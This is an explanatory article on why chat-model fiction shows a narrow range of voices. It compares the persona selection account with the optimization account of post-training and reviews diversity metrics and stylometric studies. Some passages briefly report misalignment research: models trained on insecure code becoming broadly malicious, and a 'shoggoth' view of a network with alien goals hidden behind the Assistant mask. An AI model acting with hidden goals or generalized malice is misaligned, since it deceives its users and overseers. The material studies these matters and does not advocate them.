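# The assistant persona and the range of literary voice in chat models

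## From base model to chat assistant, and what counts as a voice

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude write fluent fiction, but they tend to write it in a few similar voices. Each started as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, and base models can continue a page in almost any voice, from a ship's log to a comic monologue. Researchers disagree about why chat models show less of this range. One explanation is that the chat format and the Assistant, the single helpful character that training attaches to it, confine the model to writing as one author, while the other voices remain in the network unused. Another is that training towards the answers judges prefer has narrowed the network itself, so changing the format or character would restore little of the range. Comparing these explanations requires knowing how a base model becomes an assistant and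 being clear about what has narrowed, because "voice", "style" and "diversity" mean different things.

### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, adjusts the model on an enormous body of books, web pages, code and forum threads so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. It minimizes the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

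A network trained on this objective learns voice because voice helps it predict text, even though voice is not an explicit part of the objective. Suppose a page opens with clipped sentences, a first-person speaker and the slang of a particular decade. Writers seldom change their manner halfway down a page, so a network that expects more of the same will predict better than one that ignores the manner. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that later training picks out one character from the many a base model can simulate. They give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a short office story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David writes a lukewarm reference. They argue that completing such a story requires a model of what Linda and David believe and want, and also of the story's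 "implicit author".

Base models imitate human style well but imperfectly. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models' continuations of human texts with the originals, and a Llama 3.1 base model did best overall. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which summarizes that work, reports that base models generally kept to the style of a genre better than instruction-tuned ones, although every model differed from the original texts in some respects and did worse in Czech than in English.

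A base model continues whatever text it is given, which makes it awkward to use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, shows a large Llama base model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. A post-trained model, Tülu 3, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

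### Post-training

Post-training is all the training after that point. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described an early recipe, which turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and later recipes build on it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but the data are requests paired with good answers, all in one dialogue format. Developers usually compute the loss on the answers alone, so the model does not learn to write the user's part. After this stage, Lambert writes, a specific sequence of tokens is enough to make the model reply with "a more defined, assistant persona".

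In preference optimization, a judge, either a person or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score r. The probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is modelled as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and updates the chat model on the pairs themselves. Both methods work on whole answers and push the model towards chosen answers and away from rejected ones.

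Many training recipes now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code. Stories have no correct answer to check, so this stage probably affects fiction mostly as a side effect.

Lambert credits the first stage largely with format and the second largely with style. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same training that installs the Assistant also rewards a manner of writing. The base model's range should survive inside the chat model if post-training mostly draws on abilities the model already has. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that its procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and reported that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes a model towards the rewarded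 or demonstrated answers, has grown since. Lambert is sympathetic to the unlocking picture but thinks it likely to hold only for lighter recipes than the ones behind current frontier models.

### One story request, three ways

The same story can reach a model in several forms.

| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Bare opening line | My brother sold the boat in March and did not tell our mother until the summer. |
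| Plain instruction | Write a short story about a man who sells the family boat without telling his mother. |
| Full chat template | A marker that opens the text; a header containing the word "user"; the instruction above; a marker that ends the turn; a header containing the word "assistant"; then nothing |

The bare opening line is enough to suggest a first-person narrator who uses plain words and holds back a grievance. Nothing in the prompt mentions an assistant or a request. A base model treats the line as the start of a story by whoever would write such a sentence, and the most likely continuation keeps that person's style.

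A plain instruction to write a story resembles an item in a list of writing exercises or on a homework sheet, so a base model may well continue with a second exercise. In an example OpenAI published, GPT-3 was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and instead wrote similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Fortune (2022) used nearly the same prompt to show how hard the system was to steer. The instruction implies that someone is setting a task but leaves open who will carry it out. A chat model given only that sentence will usually write the story, even without a marker showing whose turn it is, because its post-training consisted of answering requests.

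A chat template supplies that announcement. *DUET* (2026) reproduces the template for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and the version in the table follows it. After the opening marker, a pair of markers encloses the word "user" to show that the next text comes from the person typing. Another marker closes that turn. The template ends with the same pair of markers around the word "assistant", so the next token the model produces is the first token of the assistant's turn. Templates also allow a third role, system, for standing instructions that precede the conversation; Lambert's example tells a chatbot to always answer in the style of a pirate. Some templates fill the system turn by default. The template of Dream-7B, which *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints, inserts "You are a helpful assistant".

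In this third form, the prompt names the Assistant as the writer of a story for a user. If a brother narrates the story, he is a character the Assistant has made up.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested two formats that fall between the full template and the plain instruction. One, a "fake template", keeps the layout but replaces the markers with meaningless look-alikes. The other, a minimal dialogue, drops the markers and keeps only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Such variants help separate the effects of format and training, which ordinary comparisons of base and chat models change together. In *Narrative Flattening*, for example, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave their base model raw story openings and gave the post-trained versions an instruction inside the template. The step from base model to SFT in their results therefore mixes a change of format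 with a change of training, as they acknowledge.

### Author, narrator, style and diversity

The Living Handbook of Narratology's *Author* entry defines the author as the intellectual creator of a text. When a machine writes, the author might be the user, the company, or the people whose books went into the training data, but discussing voice doesn't require deciding which.

Margolin (2012), in *Narrator*, defines the narrator as the highest-level speaking position within a text, and adds that readers can assign one to any narrative without knowing whether the words came from "a human being or a computer program". One author can have many narrators, as in Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, which is built from the reports of several speakers, none of whom ranks above the others. Narrators range from the barely perceptible to those who say "I", address the reader and judge the characters. Margolin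 also lists a personal style of narration among the marks of a narrator's individuality. Some theorists don't accept that all stories have narrators, and for impersonal third-person fiction, some prefer to treat the actual author as the one speaking, in a game of make-believe.

A text also has an implied author. *Implied Author* (2013), in The Living Handbook of Narratology, describes this figure as one that readers reconstruct from the text each time they read it. The claim that chat models write as one author makes most sense as a claim about the implied author. If the claim is right, a chat model's pirate and its grieving widow could differ a good deal as narrators, but a reader who met them in separate stories would still guess that the same person had invented both.

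Style consists of word choice, sentence length, punctuation and figures of speech. Literary voice includes style, along with attitude and point of view, so that the prose sounds like a particular author or narrator. Two passages can match in sentence length and share of adjectives but differ in voice because one narrator despises his neighbours and the other pities them.

Diversity is a property of a set of texts, usually many samples for one prompt. A model that wrote every sample in the same excellent and distinctive voice would have no diversity of voice.

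Samples can differ in plot but share a voice. Li and colleagues took published stories from *The New Yorker*, the self-publishing site StoryStar and a series of writing workshops, and cut each one off at several points between 40% and 90% of its length. They then had versions of one open model, OLMo 32B, from four successive training stages write the rest. Each continuation inherited its story's characters and situation, so the plots still differed, but the stylistic divergence between the three sources was more than 90% lower in the final training stage's endings than in the human ones. By contrast, Raymond Queneau's French book *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same anecdote 99 times, each time in a different style. The anecdote is about a quarrel on a Paris bus and a later conversation about an overcoat button.

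### How researchers count different outputs

The most common measure of semantic diversity is embedding distance. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two texts is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors, and the score for a prompt is the average distance over all pairs of answers. Yun and colleagues computed this score for ten answers to each of 512 prompts per dataset. A score of 0 means that the embedding captures no difference between the answers.

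Topic entropy measures how varied the outputs' subjects are, regardless of the prose. In the same study, the chat model GPT-4o gave each of 1,024 outputs a single label, such as the topic of a news item. If P(e) is the share of outputs with label e, the entropy is −Σ P(e) log P(e). It is 0 when every output has the same label and highest when the outputs are spread evenly over all the labels. The paper's formula also divides by the logarithm of the number of labels, which would cap the score at 1, but its results for book titles reach 4.8, so those figures are presumably entropies without the division.

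*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a measure from ecology to give the effective number of distinct outputs in a set of samples. The score is computed from a matrix K of the similarities between all n samples, where 1 means identical and 0 means wholly unlike. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). It ranges from 1, when all the samples are identical, to n, when they are all wholly unlike. Four stories made up of two unrelated pairs of duplicates have eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0, so they score exactly 2. Two stories with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

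Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output diversity with both embedding distance and the Vendi score. With 16 outputs for each story prompt, the base model Olmo 3 gave 6.9 effective outputs and its two fully post-trained descendants gave about 2.6. In one of the two, the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the paper's scale even as the outputs became more similar in meaning, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

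None of these numbers measures voice directly. Queneau's 99 versions share a single topic, so their topic entropy would be 0, and a semantic embedding would probably place many of them close together, whereas 99 different plots in one voice would score well on all three measures. Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the similarity function, so a Vendi score reflects only the differences that function can detect. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often call data "diverse" without specifying whether they mean style or meaning. They tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of known variety, and average pairwise distance, the most popular, did worse than several alternatives. With an embedding sensitive to style, the measures could no longer track differences in meaning. Presumably, a semantic embedding is likewise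 poor at tracking differences in style.

Measures of spread also don't show where a set of answers is centred. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) separates diversity, the distance of a model's answers from one another, from deviation, their distance from a reference set of ordinary answers. A set of stories can vary widely and still centre on the usual one. Of the measures in this group, the style embedding that Li and colleagues used comes closest to measuring voice. Its makers trained it to disregard content, but it covers only style, and a narrator's attitude or point of view can change without changing the embedding much.

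The range of voices may be narrow because the model writes every story as one character, the Assistant, or because training rewarded a narrow range of prose, whichever character is writing.

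## The theory that a chat model plays one character among many

The idea that a chat model writes every story as one character comes from the simulator account, which describes a language model as an imitator of many possible authors and characters, including the Assistant. Most of the account's developers wanted to predict how AI systems would behave, and they mention fiction mainly for illustration. Deriving a claim about literary voice from their account takes several further steps, and the last is much weaker than the rest.

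### From "Simulators" to the persona selection model

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, gave the theory its name. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it appeared in September 2022, just before ChatGPT. The essay's main example is GPT-3. Writers on AI safety had been asking whether advanced AI would be an agent with goals, an oracle that answers questions or a tool. The essay argues that a text predictor is none of these and works more like the laws of physics. Those laws determine what is likely to happen next in any situation, while goals and knowledge belong to the people in it. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails, so the result reflects what the student knows, not a property of physics. In this analogy, the network is the simulator, and the people who appear in its text are "simulacra".

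The essay argues that characters in a model's stories are "implicitly puppeteered by a virtual author", whose intentions may conflict with theirs, as when a plot needs the villain to fail. It also argues that a model can play characters who aren't in its training data. Language builds new meanings out of familiar parts, so a prompt can describe someone who never existed and the model can continue in that person's manner. The essay contrasts prediction with reinforcement learning, where the trained system and the agent it behaves as tend to be the same thing. Chat models get both kinds of training, so it isn't obvious which side of the contrast applies to them.

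*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to dialogue. In the simplest case, a developer gives a base model the start of a script, with a description of the model's part and some sample exchanges. The model continues the script as that character plausibly would. The paper compares the model to an improvising actor, because the part is never fully settled in advance. At each point many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

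They illustrate the theory with the game of 20 questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, without picking an object. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Similarly, if the prompt for a story leaves room for several possible authors, regenerating the story may bring out a different one.

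Shanahan and colleagues also deny that a base model has a "true authentic voice". This implies that removing the Assistant would bring back a range of voices rather than one suppressed natural voice. But their analysis concerns the base model. They give only one sentence to the reinforcement learning used to make commercial chatbots safe, remarking that it can "attenuate a model's creativity".

The question of who the Assistant is became prominent with *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay on the character's nature and history. When developers first asked base models to play a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training data had no examples of how one talks. Developers supplied a sketch. Marks and colleagues mention one from 2021 that consisted of fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. Such a sketch leaves out nearly everything a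 novelist would want to know about the character, including what it finds funny and how it would tell a story, and the model had to fill in the rest.

In the persona selection model of February 2026, Marks and colleagues also describe how training changes this character. Training on an answer to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. This would explain some odd results. For instance, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant now lived in the nineteenth century. Training on clear, well-organized answers might likewise give the Assistant other traits of the person who would write them, including that person's idea of a good short story.

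### From one character to one voice

The argument about fiction has four premises:

1. A base model can write as many different authors.
2. The chat format selects one of them, the Assistant.
3. The Assistant is a helpful explainer.
4. When a helpful explainer writes stories, they sound like a helpful explainer's.

If all four are true, chat-model stories will share a voice whatever they are about.

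There is good evidence that base models can write as many authors, though much of it concerns conversation. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested how well base models and their instruction-tuned versions could write the next human message in Reddit threads and chatbot logs. They used MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely two collections of text match in what they cover. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 against the human messages, and the tuned models scored substantially lower. The score relies on a semantic embedding, and Kang and colleagues warn that such embeddings typically miss the emotional and cultural state behind an utterance, which is a large part of voice. Another test avoids this weakness by comparing the probabilities a model gives to human messages and to its own. For base models the two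 were nearly equal, while the tuned models gave their own output very high probability and human writing much less.

"Many authors" does not mean that the network stores a list of people. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents characters explicitly. For Kang and colleagues, an author is a hidden state that includes emotions, beliefs and goals. Any probability distribution over texts can be described as a mixture of authors if one can define the authors afterwards. The description is testable only if it includes the claim that the mixture shifts as a reader's guess about the author would, so that a bitter opening sentence makes bitter sentences more likely for the rest of the page.

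*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) observes that models typically default to a helpful Assistant identity. The word "assistant" in the chat header is evidence about who wrote the text below it, much like a byline. The special markers around the word provide little such evidence before post-training, because ordinary books and web pages don't contain them. Much of the chat template's effect on which character the model plays therefore comes from post-training.

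In *the void*, nostalgebraist describes the Assistant as empty at the start. A vaguely described author ought to produce varied stories, since many different people fit a vague description. Chat fiction varies less than that, so something must have filled in the character since. In the discussion below the essay, Chris Leong pointed out that developers now put much more effort into specifying the character in detail. Another commenter, janus, thought that text by earlier models in the pretraining data deeply influences later models. If that is right, a recent base model has been trained on many stories by ChatGPT, and a header announcing an AI assistant may lead it to write more stories like them. Chat models from different companies could then write alike even if their developers rewarded different things.

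The third premise, that the Assistant is a helpful explainer, combines two traits that can occur separately. Helpfulness is easy to establish, because companies prompt and fine-tune for it. Kang and colleagues found an example of the explaining manner when they gave models the part of a person planning a day out, with ten private preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. A travel assistant opened the conversation by asking how they were doing today. The human participant said they were alright, and the base model replied with a similar pleasantry. The tuned model replied that it was good, that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations, and that the places should be COVID-friendly with outdoor seating. Across model families, tuned models expressed three to seven times as many preferences per message as base models or people did.

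A story written this way would have characters who announce their motives as soon as they come in. However, the cause may be something other than character. The tuned models had been told to simulate a user, and Kang and colleagues note that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat words in its prompt as instructions. A model could recite the whole list because it has learned to act on everything it is given, even if it doesn't have an explainer's personality. A helpful person doesn't have to explain things either; a ghostwriter, for example, helps a client by sounding like the client.

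### Must an assistant's story sound like an assistant?

The weakest premise is that an explainer's stories sound like an explainer, because one author can write many narrators. A schoolteacher can write a convincing murderer, and the Assistant might also write convincing narrators unlike itself.

Marks and colleagues describe a spectrum of views about what, if anything, lies behind the Assistant, with different consequences for fictional narrators. On the "actor" view, one persona plays another. A faithful actor keeps its own aims out of the performance, while an unfaithful one distorts the part. If this view is extended to fiction, a faithful Assistant asked to narrate as a spiteful widow would sound like one. If its stories sounded like an assistant's instead, it would have to be an unfaithful actor or a poor one.

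On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it. In a strict version, the engine does nothing but prediction, so the sound of a story depends on how the network predicts the Assistant would write fiction. A looser version allows lightweight changes to the engine, such as a filter on all output. A taste for tidy prose could work like such a filter, and it would then affect every character the engine ran. The "router" view adds a mechanism that chooses which persona to run. This mechanism could learn to give all story requests to one dependable storyteller, and the fiction would then be uniform without sounding like an assistant's. Marks and colleagues also consider an "author" who writes a whole narrative with the Assistant as one of its characters, so the implied author of a chat-model story might be someone other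 than the Assistant. The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, is at the far end of the spectrum. On this view, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask, which has no clear consequence for prose style.

The Assistant's manner may show through in the stories it writes. A model that predicts how a helpful professional would write a story may predict competent amateur work, even if the same network could do better when continuing a novel. Similarly, Marks and colleagues note that a base model that can write good code often writes worse code, because worse code is often the more probable continuation. Graders may add to the effect if they judge stories by the standards they apply to other answers, such as clarity and a satisfying finish.

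The persona selection model also gives a reason to expect that training can make a chat model a more versatile storyteller. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests sometimes become broadly malicious. This doesn't happen when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, because the answers then show only that the model follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. By the same reasoning, training on cruel first-person stories that users asked for should teach the model that the Assistant can act, and enough of this training should make it versatile. If chat models lack versatility, the training may have included too few such stories, or the judges may have marked them down.

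The simulator account explains why a chat model would have a default voice. To explain why the model would fail to drop that voice when asked, the account needs an extra assumption about how well the Assistant plays other characters or how training affected those performances.

### Selection and optimization as formulas

The difference between the rival explanations is easier to see in their mathematics. The selection formula is

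p(text | context) = Σ p(author | context) × p(text | author, context)

where the sum runs over all possible authors. Kang and colleagues write it as an integral over hidden author states, which comes to the same thing. To generate a story in this way, one draws an author from those the context makes plausible and then draws a text by that author. A chat header changes the result by changing p(author | context). In the pure form of the account, that is all it does, and each author still writes as before.

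For optimization, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, begin with the usual objective of reward-based training. The tuned model should earn a high average reward r, minus a penalty of 1/β times its divergence from the base model. The divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Among all possible models, the best solution for each context is

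tuned(text | context) ∝ base(text | context) × exp(β × r(context, text))

where ∝ means that one divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β weakens the penalty and so means more optimization pressure. (Many other papers define β the other way up.) Rewards act exponentially, so small preferences can have large effects. A reward gap of 0.1 at β = 30 changes the odds between two texts exactly as much as a gap of 1 at β = 3.

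Suppose a base model has four possible narrators for the story of the brother who sold the boat. A patient explainer narrates 40% of its versions, the resentful brother himself 30%, a deadpan neighbour 20% and a rambling aunt 10%. For simplicity, this example treats each narrator as a separate author.

A chat header that is 20 times as likely to precede the explainer's text as anyone else's raises the explainer's weight to 0.4 × 20 = 8, while the other three keep a combined weight of 0.6. The explainer's share is then 8 / 8.6, or 93%. Training the model without the header, with a reward of 1 for the explainer and 0 for the others at β = 3, also gives 93%, because it multiplies the explainer's weight by exp(3), or about 20.1.

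| Narrator | Base model | After either change | Header removed, if the header selected the narrator | Header removed, if training tilted every context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient explainer | 40% | 93% | 40% | 93% |
| Resentful brother | 30% | 3.5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| Deadpan neighbour | 20% | 2.3% | 20% | 2.3% |
| Rambling aunt | 10% | 1.2% | 10% | 1.2% |

If the four narrators are treated as completely different from one another, the effective number of narrators, calculated as in the Vendi score, drops from 3.6 to 1.4 in both cases. No statistic computed from stories written under the header could distinguish the two cases, because a reward that depends only on who is writing multiplies that author's share, just as evidence about who is writing does.

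Selection and a tilt lead to different results when the header is removed. Under selection, removing the header also removes the evidence for the explainer, so its share falls back to 40%. If the network has learned a tilt for every context, the share stays at 93%. The optimization formula does not determine whether the tilt will be that general. It gives the best solution separately for each context, but training covers only some contexts, and for an assistant nearly all of them are conversations in the chat format. What the network does with a bare opening line therefore depends on how its training generalizes.

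The example is too simple because judges reward texts, and they seldom know or care who the implied author is. Suppose they give a reward of 1 to stories that end with a lesson. Before training, the explainer ends 50% of his stories this way and the aunt ends 10% of hers this way. Training at β = 3 raises his figure to 95% and hers to 69%. A user who asks for the aunt and gets her will now usually get a story that ends with a lesson. Her subject matter and vocabulary may be intact, but she has become more like the other narrators, and changing the shares of the four narrators would not undo this.

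### Training as the source of the persona

The persona and optimization explanations partly overlap, because in a real chat model the 20 to 1 ratio favouring the explainer would itself come largely from supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. It is more useful to distinguish three ways that training may have narrowed the model's range of voice: tying one author to the chat header, favouring that author in every context, or changing how all the authors write. A single training run could do some of each.

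Marks and colleagues discuss a strict view that fine-tuning is equivalent to conditioning, with training examples acting only as evidence about the author, raising the weight of hypotheses that predicted them and lowering the rest. They consider this somewhat too strong. In their experience, a post-trained model given text without chat formatting mostly continues it as a base model would, but they also report cases of persona leakage, in which the Assistant's traits appear outside its turn. The research they cite on whether post-training teaches anything fundamentally new is mixed. One group found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes unlike those in their pretraining data, while another found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles gained abilities their base versions seemed to lack.

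Several people made stronger objections in the comments on nostalgebraist's essay. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, imagined a model with only two personas, one good and one bad. He suggested that the content of the pretraining data might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, whereas post-training applies many orders of magnitude more optimization. The 20 to 1 header in the boat example is worth a little over four bits. Hubinger was discussing whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous, but his objection also applies here. With enough post-training, it would hardly matter whether the base model started with the aunt at 10% or 30%.

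Vivek Hebbar worried in the same discussion that training would be "extremely non-Bayesian", in which case updating the odds on various authors would be a poor guide to what training does. David Krueger suspected that the simulator view becomes less accurate over time. He wrote that post-training seems to concentrate a model on a default persona, and that some personas may influence how the model plays the others. If he is right, a story narrated by the widow could show some of the Assistant's traits even when the widow was successfully selected. These were brief comments on a blog post, without supporting experiments, and none was about prose.

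Dierking and colleagues tested the effects of one-sided training, using values rather than voices. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which one answer expressed, for example, an individualist outlook and the other a collectivist one. They trained models towards one side of each of six such value dimensions and saved copies during training. They then measured a model's default, which was its answer to a neutral prompt. They also measured its steerability, which was its ability to follow either outlook when a prompt described that outlook and told the model to answer accordingly.

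With supervised fine-tuning, the three models tested chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and declined more gradually. Both effects also appeared with DPO and RLHF, where a larger β reduced steerability further for the same number of training steps. The effects spread to topics left out of the training and to answers in the models' own words, though steerability in free-form answers declined later. If training changed only the character a model plays by default, that would explain the shift toward the trained side, but not why the models became less able to play other characters.

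In the example with four narrators, the same request can succeed or fail depending on how strongly the model is tilted towards the explainer. Suppose a user describes the aunt in words that favour her by 100 to 1. The aunt would narrate 92% of the base model's stories, but only 54% after a tilt towards the explainer at β = 3, and 6% at β = 6. A chat header that favoured the explainer equally strongly would have the same effect, so failure to produce the aunt does not by itself identify the cause.

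Dierking and colleagues also looked at why steering failed. In most cases, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested outlook. In only a small share did it recognize the outlook but refuse to go along with it. Further training purely on recognizing outlooks restored much of the steerability while mostly preserving the default. The trained models had therefore probably kept the ability to give the other answers but lost much of the connection between a description of an outlook and the answers that express it. Literary voices could likewise remain in a model but become harder to elicit. The analogy is limited, because recognizing an individualist answer is much easier than sustaining a narrator for ten pages, and the study's original training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training pursues many aims at once.

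Preferences among texts don't always narrow a model's output much, either. Kang and colleagues built "tandem" systems in which a base model wrote several candidate messages and a tuned model picked one without editing it. On Reddit conversations, the chosen messages were nearly as diverse as the base model's. Choosing from a handful of candidates is only weak selection, and the tuned model was choosing for fit with the conversation. How much variety a model loses must depend on what is rewarded and how strongly the model is trained towards it, as well as on whether there is a reward.

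### What each account predicts

In their pure forms, the two accounts differ on whether training narrowed the model's range of voice only in the chat format or in every context, so they lead to different predictions.

| Experiment | Selection predicts | Optimization predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing ordinary chat-model stories with human ones | The stories share habits with the Assistant's other answers, such as explaining and reassuring | The stories share whatever judges prefer in fiction, whether or not it suits an assistant |
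| Removing the chat template | Variety returns to roughly the base model's level, above all after a bare opening line | The stories stay narrow |
| Asking for another author or narrator | A full enough description brings out a distinct voice | The characters change, but the rewarded habits appear in all of them |
| Comparing training stages | Most of the narrowing comes with SFT, when the header acquires its meaning | The narrowing grows with optimization pressure, including during preference optimization |
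| Studying the network's internals | The network represents the Assistant while it writes stories, and weakening that representation frees other voices | Weakening that representation changes who seems to be speaking but leaves most of the narrow style |

Comparing finished stories is the least decisive of these tests, because judges who reward assistants will often like assistant-like prose. Removing the chat template is the most direct test, but the result depends on the prompt that replaces it. A plain instruction can be enough to make a chat model answer as an assistant, so a voice that stayed narrow after an instruction would be weaker evidence against selection than one that stayed narrow after the first line of a story.

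Responses to requests for another voice should be interpreted with similar caution. A strong enough description can overcome either a header or a fixed tilt, as the aunt's 54% shows, so a recognizable aunt is weak evidence about which of them is the cause. A better test is to ask for many narrators and check whether they share endings, rhythms or attitudes that the base model's versions lack. Even shared habits could come from an Assistant character that plays other roles poorly, unless they persist without the template.

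Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is hard to interpret in comparisons of training stages because it both gives the assistant header its meaning and exerts optimization pressure. Dierking and colleagues describe an idealized case with one fixed answer to each training prompt, where the best solution gives that answer a probability of 1. Selection therefore predicts a large drop in variety at SFT, but the drop would also occur if the example stories were all alike. Training on the same varied stories with and without the chat header would distinguish between these explanations, since only the header would differ.

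## What readers and style measurements find in chat-model fiction

Linguists have counted grammatical features in model prose, and readers and professional writers have described what bothers them about it. Some of the habits they report would suit a helpful assistant, but others, such as ornate metaphor, are hard to connect with one. Finished stories alone can't show whether a persona or optimization narrowed a model's range, but either explanation has to account for these habits.

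### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared human prose with that of base and chat models across several genres, including fiction. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, gave a model the first passage and prompted it for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The second passage was the human continuation, used for comparison. They tested GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o Mini, and the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes. They measured 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to distinguish kinds of writing, such as average word length and hedging phrases.

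The Llama base models used these features at rates close to human ones. The chat models wrote denser prose, heavy with nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did, in sentences such as "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 2.1 times as often. A simple classifier that used a weighted sum of the features to distinguish one model's texts from human ones was right about 75% of the time for the base models and more than 90% of the time for the chat models. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

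The chat models also overused certain words. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The chat versions of Llama also overused "camaraderie" and "palpable", though less heavily, and overused "unease" most. Certain obscenities appeared less than a hundredth as often as in human texts. Whole phrases also recur. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in its model-written texts and 870 times in its large human corpus.

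Reinhart and colleagues' figures pool all the genres, but Reinhart's notes page *LLM style* adds that the models' prose was more academic even when they were continuing fiction or television scripts. Many of the words the models favour would be unremarkable in a novel, but they stand out because the models also use them in news reports and academic articles. The chat models thus combine scholarly grammar with sentimental vocabulary across genres.

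*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* used the same kind of continuation test on 16 models and broke some results down by genre. It also compared GPT-3.5 in chat mode with GPT-3.5 in completion mode, which continues a text. On the scales for how personally involved and how narrative a text is, the two modes differed mainly in fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, and hardly differed in newspaper and academic prose. Both versions had been through preference training, so the difference must come from either the chat format or some further tuning for chat.

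The same study tried two system prompts on the chat version of GPT-3.5. One was a short instruction to continue the text in the same style. The other reproduced ChatGPT's long system prompt, which begins "You are ChatGPT", and put the request to continue after the passage. With the long prompt, the model's style was closer to that of the newer GPT-4 models than to its own style with the short prompt. Telling a model that it is ChatGPT can therefore change its prose without further training, although the position of the request may have contributed to the shift.

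Most of the 16 models also moved texts towards "explicit reference", spelling out what they were talking about where the human author had relied on the situation to make it clear. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did much better on this scale. This could be because it had no instruction tuning or because its training data contained no text by earlier language models.

In one example of these shifts from the study, a memoirist describes having said "Hope so!" for years as a sort of apology in advance. The Llama base model continued the passage with the fear of risking too much. GPT-4.5 wrote that hope is "brave, grounding, life-giving" and then described a husband named Derek, ill with a virus and sinking into the sofa.

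Base models also have faults, which averages can hide. A base model can match human rates of participles and pronouns and still lose track of who is telling the story. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, one text by the smaller Llama base model repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times. In the Czech half of the benchmark, most base models produced nothing usable because they repeated fragments or switched to English.

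### Originality and pleasantness

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with several post-trained versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing bias.

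The creative writing test used four-line poems on four topics, including coffee and sleep. For each topic, it included five poems from the base model and five from each of two post-trained versions. People compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. Each combination of topic and quality had 60 comparisons, for a total of 720.

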